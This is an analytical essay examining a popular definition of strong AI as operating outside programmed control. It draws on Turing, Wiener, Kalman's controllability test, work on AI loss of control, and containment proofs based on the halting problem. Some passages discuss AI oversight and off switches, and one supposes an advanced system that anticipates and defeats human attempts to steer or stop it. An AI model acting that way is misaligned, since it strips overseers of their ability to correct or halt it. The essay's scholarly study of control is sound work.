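# Defining strong AI by freedom from programmed control and the creation of new information

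## What the definition says and where it comes from

Some writers use "strong AI" for a machine that has a mind, and others for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. In a third usage, common in popular writing, a system is strong AI if it operates outside programmed control and creates new information instead of only processing what people gave it. In this usage, all other AI is weak AI, which carries out the tasks its programmers set.

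This third proposal (the definition, for short) has two parts. The control clause requires the system to operate outside programmed control, and the creation clause requires it to create new information. The definition comes with the inference that if oversight and governance can control a system, then the system is an ordinary algorithm and does not think for itself. Oversight means the ability of people to observe a system, correct it and stop it. Governance means the rules, duties and sanctions that people impose on a system or on those who build and run it. The definition is appealing because the question of whether someone can control a machine looks much easier than the very hard question of whether it thinks.

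The definition has no known canonical author, but parts of it appear in many places. An older version of Wikipedia's article *Weak artificial intelligence* described strong AI systems as "learning how to run independently of the programmers who programmed them". The technology site ReHack states that "Strong AI can think for itself, even outside its programming". In *What Is The Difference Between Weak (Narrow) And Strong (General) Artificial Intelligence*, Marr limits narrow AI to "a set of pre-defined functions" and expects strong AI to have a mind of its own. The contrast between creating and processing information is older. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (*Fortune*, 1964) described the computer as a device that processes data according to a program, so its conclusions follow logically from the data and program that people feed into it.

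Because the definition has no author, it has no authoritative wording, and the popular versions differ on what the AI is independent of. Wikipedia's phrase refers to independence from programmers, while ReHack's refers to independence from programming, which is code. These are different, since a program on an unattended server can run all night independently of its programmers and still follow every instruction. The inference is about independence from a third group, overseers and regulators, who may never have seen the code.

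### Lovelace, Hartree and Turing

The oldest ancestor is a remark that Ada Lovelace made in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), her commentary on a French article about the Analytical Engine, the computing machine that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Both clauses are already there in negative form: the engine originates nothing, and it works to order. (Researchers later named a test of machine originality, the Lovelace Test, after her.)

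Lovelace did expect the engine to influence science indirectly. In a continuation that Libarynth's *the analytical engine* reproduces, she reasoned that arranging mathematical truths so that the engine could combine them would throw many subjects "into new lights". So new understanding could come out of the work, but she did not credit the engine with it.

A century later, the British physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Lovelace's remark in a 1949 book on computing machines. According to Turing (1950), Hartree wrote that the remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or equipment with something like a conditioned reflex that could serve as a basis for learning. The machines of the day did not seem to him to have that property. Hartree's phrase survives in the popular definitions, but he linked it to learning rather than to escape from control.

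Turing agreed with Hartree and went further. He argued that Lovelace had no reason, on the evidence available to her, to believe the engine could think for itself, but that it might have had this ability anyway. The engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any other digital machine, including one that thinks for itself, if such a machine is possible.

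He then took up two variants of her objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied by asking who could be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This reply limits what an objector can demand, because a standard of originality that excludes whatever grew from earlier input also excludes human work, but it does not show that machines originate anything.

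Turing answered the charge that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a man, a book or a machine. He thought the deeper mistake was to assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. People who assume this conclude that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". Turing's argument bears directly on the creation clause, because even if Burck is right that a computer's conclusions follow from its data and program, they may still be something that nobody knew.

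However, surprise is weak evidence of thought, as one of Turing's own examples shows. He put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Turing meant this to show that behaviour can follow laws that observers cannot find. It also shows that a short program that only follows its instructions can be unpredictable to anyone who sees only its replies.

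In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern defends Lovelace against these objections. He reads her sentence as saying both that a computer can do only what people know how to order and that it can do everything they know how to order. The second half explains why computers keep achieving new feats without thinking, since people have learned more about how to give the orders. He accuses Turing of exploiting the missing word "only", even though Turing includes it when he paraphrases her elsewhere in his paper. He is harsher still about the appeal to surprise, arguing that an audience is surprised when a magician's elephant vanishes but would be just as surprised if the trick failed and the elephant were still there.

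Halpern also describes something close to the inference itself. A designer may put so many layers of processing between a robot's sensors and its actions that no one can foresee what it will do, and observers may then believe that the robot is deciding. He holds that they are wrong, because the program still causes the action. If he is right, no computer could satisfy the definition's control clause, however unpredictable or hard to stop it became.

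### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The two clauses came together in an argument in the journal *Science*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute what he took to be the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human interference. On this view, machines cannot escape control because they cannot create anything new. Wiener rejected the whole argument, writing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

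Wiener's evidence was a checkers program. The simplest kind of game program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as mobility and pieces won or lost, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time, calculates from the record of past games which weighting would have best matched the wins, and plays on with that weighting. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the machine could beat its programmer. The list of factors stayed fixed, but he saw originality in the tactics and even in the weighting of the strategy, and he concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

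Wiener's phrase "completely effective" is careful, because he did not claim that the checkers player could resist being switched off, and he allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. He worried that a machine can act faster than people can follow, so that they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

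Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's learning checkers program, answered in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, barring malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. To think otherwise, Samuel held, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's. He evidently expected readers to find both options absurd, though Turing had left the second one open in his remark about the planted seed.

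Wiener was writing about whether people can foresee what a machine will do and intervene in time, while Samuel was writing about whose purposes the machine serves. A checkers program can beat its author with moves he never anticipated while serving only the goal he gave it, and this describes Samuel's actual program fairly well. Wiener had once made the same distinction as Samuel. Reviewing one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) quoted with approval its judgment that the dangers of machines "are not those of an independent will" but come from human stupidity in material form. He thought this still valid, and he called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession". Anyone who uses the control clause has to choose between Wiener's test and Samuel's, because the same machine can be free of control by one and not by the other.

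Wiener's sentence "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together" looks like a direct source of the inference that whatever can be governed does not think. He was writing about slave owners who wanted their slaves to be both clever and obedient. But his claim is about a tension between two extremes, and his example, a Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman, could think even though another man owned him.

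### Two other things called strong AI

The philosopher John Searle introduced the best-known academic sense of "strong AI" in 1980, as the name of a thesis that he then attacked. The thesis, in a passage quoted in The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*, is that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Searle argued that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything, however intelligent its behaviour looks.

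The definition reverses this usage. Believers in strong AI in Searle's sense hold that a machine has a mind because it follows the right program. Under the definition, a machine has a mind only once its program no longer controls it, so a machine that follows its program exactly does not qualify. Supporters of the definition cannot easily borrow Searle's criticism either, because it applies to running any program, even on a computer that no one can supervise.

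The other common sense of "strong AI" concerns breadth. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses "weak AI" for systems narrower than human intelligence, such as chess computers and route planners, and "strong AI" for systems closer to human intelligence in flexibility or generality. He regards strong AI in this sense as increasingly a reality, citing chatbots that can converse and write on many subjects. Artificial general intelligence is the further stage at which a system equals or exceeds people across many tasks. A chatbot's range of subjects counts towards strong AI in List's sense even if a company can retrain it, filter its answers or shut it down, whereas under the definition that control would make it an ordinary algorithm. Popular accounts often mix the two senses. ReHack, for example, treats "general AI" as a synonym for strong AI and then describes a machine that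 thinks outside its programming.

### Algorithms, programming and training

Halpern defines an algorithm as a complete, closed procedure for a well-defined task, with a finite number of steps that any person of ordinary ability and education could carry out. Long division is an example. A traditional programmer writes out the steps for doing the task, whereas a programmer who trains a system writes a procedure for adjusting its values based on examples or results, and the adjusted values then determine how the system does the task. Samuel's checkers program was an early example of training, and today's generative systems, which produce new content from statistical patterns in their training data, use it on a much larger scale.

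Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes lesser rules that hold only for a time, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. He added that the machine's teacher will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He suggested that intelligent behaviour is presumably a departure from the "completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", but "a rather slight one" that stops short of randomness or pointless loops. This is probably the closest the early literature comes to the control clause, though it is a much weaker claim.

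Training makes the phrase "only an algorithm" ambiguous. If an algorithm is any finite procedure that a computer can execute, then trained systems run algorithms, but so would a digital system that nobody could control, so whether people can govern a system has no bearing on whether it runs an algorithm. If an algorithm is instead a procedure whose steps people wrote and understand, then a trained system may not be one even if its operator can control it. On either reading, inferring "it is only an algorithm" from "people can govern it" requires a further premise. Even if a system is an algorithm, that may not settle whether it thinks. List points out that a person is also a biophysical system of firing neurons, and that this low-level description does not make it wrong to describe the person as an agent with aims.

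### What a definition has to do

As worded, the definition counts a system as strong AI if and only if it is free from programmed control and creates new information. A system within programmed control is therefore not strong AI in this sense, but a system outside control may not be either. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener retells, the boy's broom keeps fetching water after he has lost the means to stop it, but it creates no new information. A controllable system may still think, unless thinking for oneself requires strong AI in this sense, which is the point in dispute.

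List, writing about whether AI systems can have free will, distinguishes an indicator from a criterion. His driving licence indicates that he can drive, but it is not the criterion, because the ability does not consist in holding a licence. Someone without a licence may drive well, and a licence-holder may have lost the skill. Similarly, the fact that people struggle to control a system might be a sign of something like independent thought in it. That is a weaker claim than the definition, which makes operating outside control part of what strong AI is. One clear counterexample refutes a criterion, but an indicator can still be useful despite many.

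A usable definition has to classify the clear cases correctly. Pocket calculators and route planners do not think for themselves. People are the only uncontested examples of things that do, and they live under laws, take orders from employers and can be locked up. Anyone who argues that a governable machine does not think for itself needs to explain why the same argument does not apply to people.

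The definition also has to lead two competent inspectors with the same access to a system to the same verdict, and that verdict should not change as people learn more. Halpern quotes the computer scientist Martha Pollack's complaint that once researchers solve a problem, everyone stops seeing the solution as AI and sees "just another computer system". If "outside programmed control" means only that nobody has yet explained a system's behaviour, the system will stop counting as strong AI as soon as somebody explains it, even though the system itself has not changed.

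The definition also risks being circular, which is an old problem in this field. *Can machines think?* cites a dictionary that defines a machine as a combination of moving parts "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will". By that definition, machines cannot think, and no one needs to examine one to find out. The definition of strong AI has the same problem if "algorithm" implicitly means "something that does not think", or if "new information" means whatever only a thinker could produce.

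Finally, the definition has to suit the purpose it is used for. List makes this point about free will in court. A judge who required defendants to have broken the laws of nature would rule out responsibility from the start, and could not use the concept to distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. Similarly, if Halpern is right that computers do only what their programs cause them to do, no computer meets the definition of strong AI. A philosopher who shares his view can accept that conclusion, but the definition would not help a regulator distinguish one system from another.

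## Deciding what counts as programmed control

Halpern concludes that no computer escapes control because he takes control to mean that the program causes whatever the machine does. The control clause could mean several other things. A system might count as under programmed control if:

- a person wrote the rules it follows (authorship)
- its program fixes its behaviour (determination)
- its designer can foresee its behaviour (foresight)
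- someone can steer it into the states they want (steering)
- someone can observe, correct and stop it (oversight)

These readings classify some ordinary systems differently. Under any of them, a system free from programmed control must also create new information to count as strong AI.

### Authorship, determination and foresight

If control means that a person wrote the rules, then no trained classifier is controlled. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as email into spam and ordinary mail, and it does so using weights that were set by training and not written by anyone. Likewise, nobody writes the slope when a spreadsheet fits a straight line to last year's house prices. Many systems also mix written and learned rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2, which joins a trained language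 model to a symbolic engine that searches for solutions. It is not obvious whether such a system counts as controlled under this definition.

A defender of the definition can correctly reply that people wrote the training procedure. But people directly or indirectly produced every program that has ever run. If writing a procedure that produces the rules counts as writing the rules, the authorship reading excludes every other program along with the spam filter.

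If control means that the program fixes the behaviour, all software is controlled. A processor's current instruction and the contents of memory determine its next state, so the same program with the same stored data and inputs gives the same outputs. Learning makes no difference, since learned weights are stored data. Some programs draw random numbers from a physical source such as electrical noise, but these numbers are also inputs, and the program still fixes what happens for each one. If randomness counted as freedom from control, a program that prints the result of a coin toss would qualify, and a programmer could free any system by adding a line of code that draws a random number.

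The determination reading also treats causing something as the same as controlling it. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes the two by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell's flight but can't change it after firing, whereas a drone pilot can keep changing the drone's course. Someone who releases a program and loses all access to it is in the gunner's position. Halpern may therefore be right that the program causes everything the machine does, even when no person controls the machine any longer. Dennett understands free will as a powerful ability to control oneself, which he considers independent of both determinism and indeterminism.

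Wiener was concerned with foresight, which seems closer to what people worry about. But a pocket calculator's designer cannot say offhand what it will show when someone divides one ten-digit number by another, and people run most programs because they do not know the answer. If foresight means knowing the output in advance, neither calculators nor Turing's small program on the Manchester computer are under programmed control. If it means being able to work out the output given enough time and paper, the designer can foresee whatever the program determines, and all software is under control again.

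A defender might look for something in between, such as foreseeing the general character of the behaviour. The author of a chess program can foresee that it will make legal moves and will probably beat her, but not which moves it will make. Whether she can foresee its behaviour then depends on how finely someone describes it, and the definition gives no guidance on this. The verdict would also change whenever she studied her program more closely. (Mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict what every program will do, but this limits what anyone can check and does not single out programs that think.)

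### Steering and stopping

Dennett had defined control much earlier, in *Elbow Room* (1984), in a way that fits the steering reading. A controls B if and only if A can drive B into "whichever of B's normal range of states A wants B to be in". The controller must therefore have wants, which rules out gravity and the wind. Control only requires power over B's normal range of states, so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. Dennett added that if A wants B in some state that B is capable of, but has no way of getting it there, then to that extent A does not control B. Control therefore comes in degrees. A user who can get a chatbot to write about anything, but cannot get it to stop apologising, has substantial but incomplete control over it.

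On this reading, the candidates for strong AI are the systems that nobody can drive into a chosen state. These include a fair roulette wheel, since casinos take care to ensure that nobody can steer the ball to a chosen number. They also include electronic roulette, which is software that its owner has deliberately made unsteerable.

In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a controller needs. He used "variety" for the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose that 12 different disturbances can hit a system, that its controller has 3 possible responses, and that under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce the wanted outcome for at most one disturbance, so the controller can produce it for at most 3 of the 12. Even with the best choice of responses, the 12 disturbances lead to at least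 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. To bring every disturbance to a single outcome, the controller needs at least 12 responses. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up by writing that only variety can destroy variety.

Chin and colleagues apply the law more loosely to a heating system. A heater lacks the variety to keep a room warm if it is too weak for a blizzard or if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that is powerful enough for the blizzard will still fail if someone has capped its power to save fuel.

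Ashby's law doesn't apply to an off switch. The calculation depends on different disturbances having different outcomes under the same response, but pressing the switch always gives the same outcome, a stopped machine, whatever the machine was doing. A person with only an off switch can therefore stop a system far too complicated for them to steer. This is the main reason to distinguish oversight from steering. Someone may be able to switch off a trading program without knowing how to make it buy the right shares, while a customer may be able to talk a shop's chatbot into almost anything without being able to switch it off. The switch is still useful only to someone who knows when to press it, which was Wiener's point about the bottle factory.

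If control means oversight, a system is a candidate for strong AI when people cannot observe, correct and stop it. A computer worm that copies itself between machines faster than anyone can remove it is a candidate, even if its code is short and simple. A space probe with a dead radio receiver is also a candidate. If the probe's transmitter still works, engineers can observe it but cannot correct or stop it. Anyone using this definition would need to specify whether losing one of these abilities is enough or whether people must lose all three.

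*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) calls a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe "in every sense fully controllable" because people can verify its source code. That is right for someone who has the code and the machine it runs on. But if the program is running on a server its owner can no longer access, the owner cannot stop it, even though it still only plays tic-tac-toe.

### Kalman's test

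Control engineers have an exact version of the steering question. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system as controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs takes it to any other state in a finite number of steps. For a linear system that moves in discrete steps, the rule of motion is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers giving the state at step t, and u(t) is the controller's chosen input. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes where the input acts. Kalman's test places the columns B, AB and so on up to A^(n−1)B side by side in a matrix and finds its rank, the number of independent directions among the columns. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n. This works because B gives the direction in which an input immediately pushes the state, AB gives the direction of that push one step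 later, and powers of A beyond n−1 never add a new direction.

For example, the state of a cart on a frictionless track consists of two numbers, position and speed. Each step adds the speed to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. This gives A = [[1,1],[0,1]], where each inner bracket is a row.

Suppose first that the controller has a motor that changes the speed, so B = (0,1). Then AB = (1,1), and the matrix [B, AB] is [[0,1],[1,1]]. Its determinant is −1, so its rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. To move the cart from rest at position 0 to rest at position 5, the controller applies an input of 5 and then −5. After the first step the cart is at position 0 with speed 5, and after the second it is at position 5 with speed 0. Two inputs are enough to move the cart from any position a and speed b to any position p and speed v. The first input is p − a − 2b and the second is v − p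 + a + b.

Now suppose the controller has no motor but can shift the cart along the track at each step, so B = (1,0). Then AB is also (1,0), the matrix is [[1,1],[0,0]], and the rank is 1. The cart is not controllable because no input changes its speed, so if it starts at speed 3, it stays at speed 3.

The matrix A is the same in both cases, so the two carts would behave identically without input. They differ only in where the controller can act, and this difference determines whether the cart is controllable. Both carts are deterministic, since the current state and the input fix the next state. Yampolskiy remarks that controlling deterministic systems is much easier than controlling others, and theoretically solvable. That may be true for someone who can rebuild the system, but the controller of the cart without a motor cannot change the cart's speed, even though the cart is fully deterministic.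 This failure doesn't suggest that the cart has any mental life, since the part outside the controller's control is a number that never changes.

If the speed is 3 and the second cart's controller has that information, it can still shift the cart back by 3 at every step and hold the position steady indefinitely. So it has no control over the speed but fully controls the position, which is enough for someone who only cares where the cart is.

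Kalman's test can overstate how much control is possible in practice, because it assumes that the controller knows A and B exactly, that nothing disturbs the system, and that inputs can be arbitrarily large. If the motor can change the speed by at most 1 at each step, moving the cart from position 0 to position 5 takes at least five steps instead of two. A controller with limited time might then fail even though the cart passes the test. The rank condition also applies only to linear systems, and today's trained AI models are not linear, so nobody can settle the status of a chatbot by computing this matrix. The example is still useful because it separates a system's behavior from a controller's ability to change it.

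### Who is in control, and of what

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on losing control of AI seldom establish what control is. Yampolskiy, for example, collects more than thirty published definitions of the AI control problem and related terms, some about keeping machines under strict human control and others about machines that do the right thing. He defines the problem himself as how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, but doesn't explain "control".

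Chin and colleagues define being in control as choosing goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably attaining them. A goal that is "a foregone conclusion" does not count, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. Someone who plays the lottery honestly does not control whether they win either. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. An entity can be a person, a company or a research community, and possibly an AI system if its behavior is sufficiently goal-directed. It can also be part of the system it uses, as a teacher is part of the arrangements by which a class learns.

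The account has four aspects, and each can fail separately. The entity must be able to set goals and replace them when they stop making sense. Its system needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. The system also needs requisite variety in Ashby's sense, and the goals of its parts must agree well enough with those of the whole.

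Chin and colleagues use a delivery company as their main example. The company sets routes and targets, and each driver decides how to drive. If a driver takes the truck over the state line and steals the parcels, the driver stays in control, but the company no longer controls whether the parcels arrive on time. The truck, the road and the driver's skills haven't changed. Control also depends on the level of the goal. If another truck breaks down, its driver loses control of that delivery, but the company can send a replacement and still deliver on time. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who is in control and at what level.

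It can also depend on the time of day. They note that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident happened outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

This account does not fit the control clause perfectly. Chin and colleagues deliberately define being in control without reference to control over some other thing, because people ultimately want things like food and shelter, and commanding a machine is at most a way to get them. They argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. The systems producing the fakes may be obeying their users perfectly. To apply this account to the control clause, someone has to add goals about the AI system itself, such as making it stop or answer truthfully. The account also lets context determine what counts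 as "plausible" and "reliable", so two competent inspectors could apply it to the same system and disagree.

The phrase "outside control" leaves out a lot. A complete statement would specify which person or organisation cannot achieve which goal concerning the system, by what means, and at what time. Being outside control is a relation, like being out of reach, so it can change even if the system does not. A jar on a high shelf is out of a child's reach but within her father's.

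However, "thinks for itself" is supposed to describe the system. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a remote server and loses the only password, so nobody at the company can correct or stop the chatbot until the password is found. The chatbot's program, weights and answers have not changed. If it did not think for itself before, it is hard to see how losing the password could make it start, or how finding the password could make it stop. Yet on the oversight reading, the chatbot is outside control while the password is lost and back under control once it is found. Some philosophers hold that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on the person's surroundings, but that is very different from holding that whether someone thinks depends on who has the password.

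Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* draws a distinction for biology that comes closer to describing the system itself. A closed-ended controller, such as a simple thermostat, has a fixed relation between input and output. An open-ended controller reliably chooses the appropriate intervention because it is appropriate. Winning argues that a purely mechanistic explanation can appeal only to closed-ended controllers, unless it also explains the mechanism by which an open-ended controller picks out the appropriate action. Whether or not that argument succeeds, the distinction concerns how a controller selects its actions, not who can interfere with it. For example, a good employee chooses appropriate actions because they are appropriate, but her manager can still redirect her or send her home.

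A controller can also be under someone else's control. Yampolskiy quotes Chong, who wrote as a control engineer that the AI control problem is "one of controlling controllers" and is not so different in principle from the problems in control textbooks. Dennett and Keith Frankish describe a drone whose control functions move on board one at a time until no agent but the drone itself controls it. The remote pilot depends on constant feedback about the effects of every joystick movement, and in the end the drone handles that feedback itself. If its owner kept a radio switch that cuts the engine, the drone would steer itself but remain under someone's oversight. List likewise asks whether an AI system has causal control over its own actions, which is a separate question from whether anyone else controls the system.

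### Control by any possible human

A defender of the definition can reply that lost passwords and missing motors only show that a particular person lacks control at a particular time. Strong AI, on this view, is whatever no possible human could control. This absolute standard no longer depends on any particular person, so meeting it looks like a fact about the system, just as being unbreakable would be a fact about a glass.

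The difficulty is deciding what a possible human is allowed to do. In Kalman's terms, suppose the controller may act on every part of the state separately. B is then the identity matrix, which has rank n by itself, so every linear system is controllable whatever A is. Similarly, someone who can write to every location in a computer's memory can put a program into any of its possible states. If possible humans have every possible means of access, they can control every digital system, and none meets the definition. The definition probably excludes people too, since a possible surgeon with a fine enough instrument could set the state of a brain in a similar way.

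If possible humans have to work from wherever they are, the standard counts as strong AI some things that nobody believes are thinking. An ordinary pocket calculator that has fallen into a black hole is beyond the control of every human who stays outside. The defender could limit possible humans to present-day tools, but then a system could stop being strong AI because somebody invented a better tool.

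A better version of the reply is to ask whether any possible human could control the system through its own inputs, such as buttons, commands or conversation. These inputs are part of how the system is built, so the answer is a fact about the system. But the test gives the wrong answers. A sealed clock with no setting knob has no inputs, so it would count as further outside control than any person who listens to requests and sometimes agrees to them.

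The absolute standard also needs a threshold for how much control counts. Chin and colleagues argue that no entity ever has absolute control of anything, because goals can always fail, control loops are never perfect, no system can counter every disturbance, and anyone who relies on others hands some control over to them. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec, who go further and hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a system, never command it. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing a system and shaping its conditions instead of controlling it, but Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they themselves mean by control. Every thermostat would count as outside control if control only had to be incomplete, while a chatbot that answers questions would not count if nobody could be able to influence the system at all.

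The defender's best example is probably a system that nobody can steer or stop because it anticipates and defeats their attempts. Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, though he allows that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations. The system's own abilities would explain why people had lost control of it, which is not true of the calculator or the clock. But the system would have had those abilities earlier, perhaps while it was still on a test machine that its builders could unplug, and the definition would count it as an ordinary algorithm until they could no longer stop it.

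## Checking whether a system is beyond control

Once an inspector has settled what control means, whose control matters and over what, she still has to find out whether a given system is outside that control. She could look for a mathematical proof, measure how well people can steer the system, or study what it has done on tasks people gave it.

### The halting problem

Claims that mathematics has shown advanced AI to be uncontrollable are often based on the halting problem, the problem of predicting whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

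The proof starts by supposing that such a procedure, H, exists. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to predict whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if H predicts that P would stop, and stops if H predicts that P would run forever. When D receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if H predicts that it stops, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

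In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result, known as Rice's theorem. If some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.

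In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply these results to AI. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a way to predict harm. To show that no general way exists, they describe a program that takes any program T and any input I, runs T on I, and then runs a routine that harms people. Running T harms nobody, because T is cut off from the outside world. The combined program therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. A method that could predict harm for every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

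This shows only that nobody can screen arbitrary programs perfectly. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language must include an operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem, and that in practice people would have to accept some error rate, though it could be very small.

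The proof does not depend on the program being intelligent. If the final routine rings a bell instead of harming people, the same argument shows that no general procedure can predict which programs will ring the bell. The combined program needs only two instructions, one to run T and one to ring the bell, and nobody would call it intelligent.

Applying the result to one system at a time, as the definition requires, is also a problem, because undecidability is a property of questions about infinitely many programs. A single program with a fixed input either does harm or does not, so a procedure that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" will be correct for it. People may not know which one is correct, but no theorem guarantees that they will never find out.

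Containment in this sense also requires a strategy that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. Stopping the harmful ones would be easy on its own, because the strategy could refuse to run anything. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, says that an operator might not know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. But the operator could set a time limit and refuse to run anything the algorithm had not cleared by then. This would block some harmless programs, which may be acceptable.

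Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. By the same reasoning, if a program's behaviour determines whether it is strong AI, no general procedure can decide this for every program. This is a weak objection to the definition, because no general procedure can identify every program that plays legal chess either, and people still recognise chess programs. If control means oversight, Rice's theorem may not apply, because whether someone can stop a program depends on passwords and switches as well as on the program's behaviour.

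### Very small machines

Alfonseca and colleagues convey how hard containment would be by comparing it with the busy beaver problem, a puzzle about Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape while moving between a fixed number of internal states. In one version, the problem is to find the largest number of steps that a machine with a given number of states can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved.

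Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since proved that the answer for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps. They reduced more than 16 trillion possible machines to 181,385,789 that needed checking, and determined whether each one stops. They checked the whole argument with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step. Methods that work on large families of machines settled nearly all the cases, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

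So people settled 181 million particular cases without a universal procedure. But some six-state machines remain unsettled, and for some slightly larger machines, the question of whether they stop is equivalent to a famous unsolved problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine just tries one even number after another. If being beyond control meant that nobody can prove what a system will do, this machine would pass the control clause until somebody settled the conjecture.

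A program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. A program that prints a million fixed sentences is long but completely predictable, while predicting what the 25-state machine will do is as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture. This weakens one of the reasons Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine would be harder to check than a busy beaver candidate, which is that it would be so much larger.

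### Checking one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, illustrates the general objection with Pythagoras' theorem, which has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers need to predict only the programs they build, and they have verified some substantial ones, including an operating system. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs. A person could work through any program with pencil and paper, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

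CSER goes a little too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Blanchard and colleagues found their hardest machines by searching through all the small ones, and nobody designed them to be difficult. But this doesn't affect CSER's main point, because an engineer can choose a program she can analyse.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge, a program that approves or rejects an AI's output for a given input. The paper shows that no procedure can decide, for every AI, whether the judge would approve all of that AI's outputs. However, a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so someone could in principle test it on all 2^L inputs of L bits. For 100 bits, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 tests, which nobody could carry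 out.

Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output and replace any rejected output with a fixed one that the judge approves. The complete system then always satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the network or can predict its outputs. The difficulty is writing a judge that rejects everything it should.

The guarantee can fail if someone runs the model in a loop, as in an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps and may never finish. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. Removing this counter changes what a designer can guarantee, but it is very unlikely to make the system start thinking for itself.

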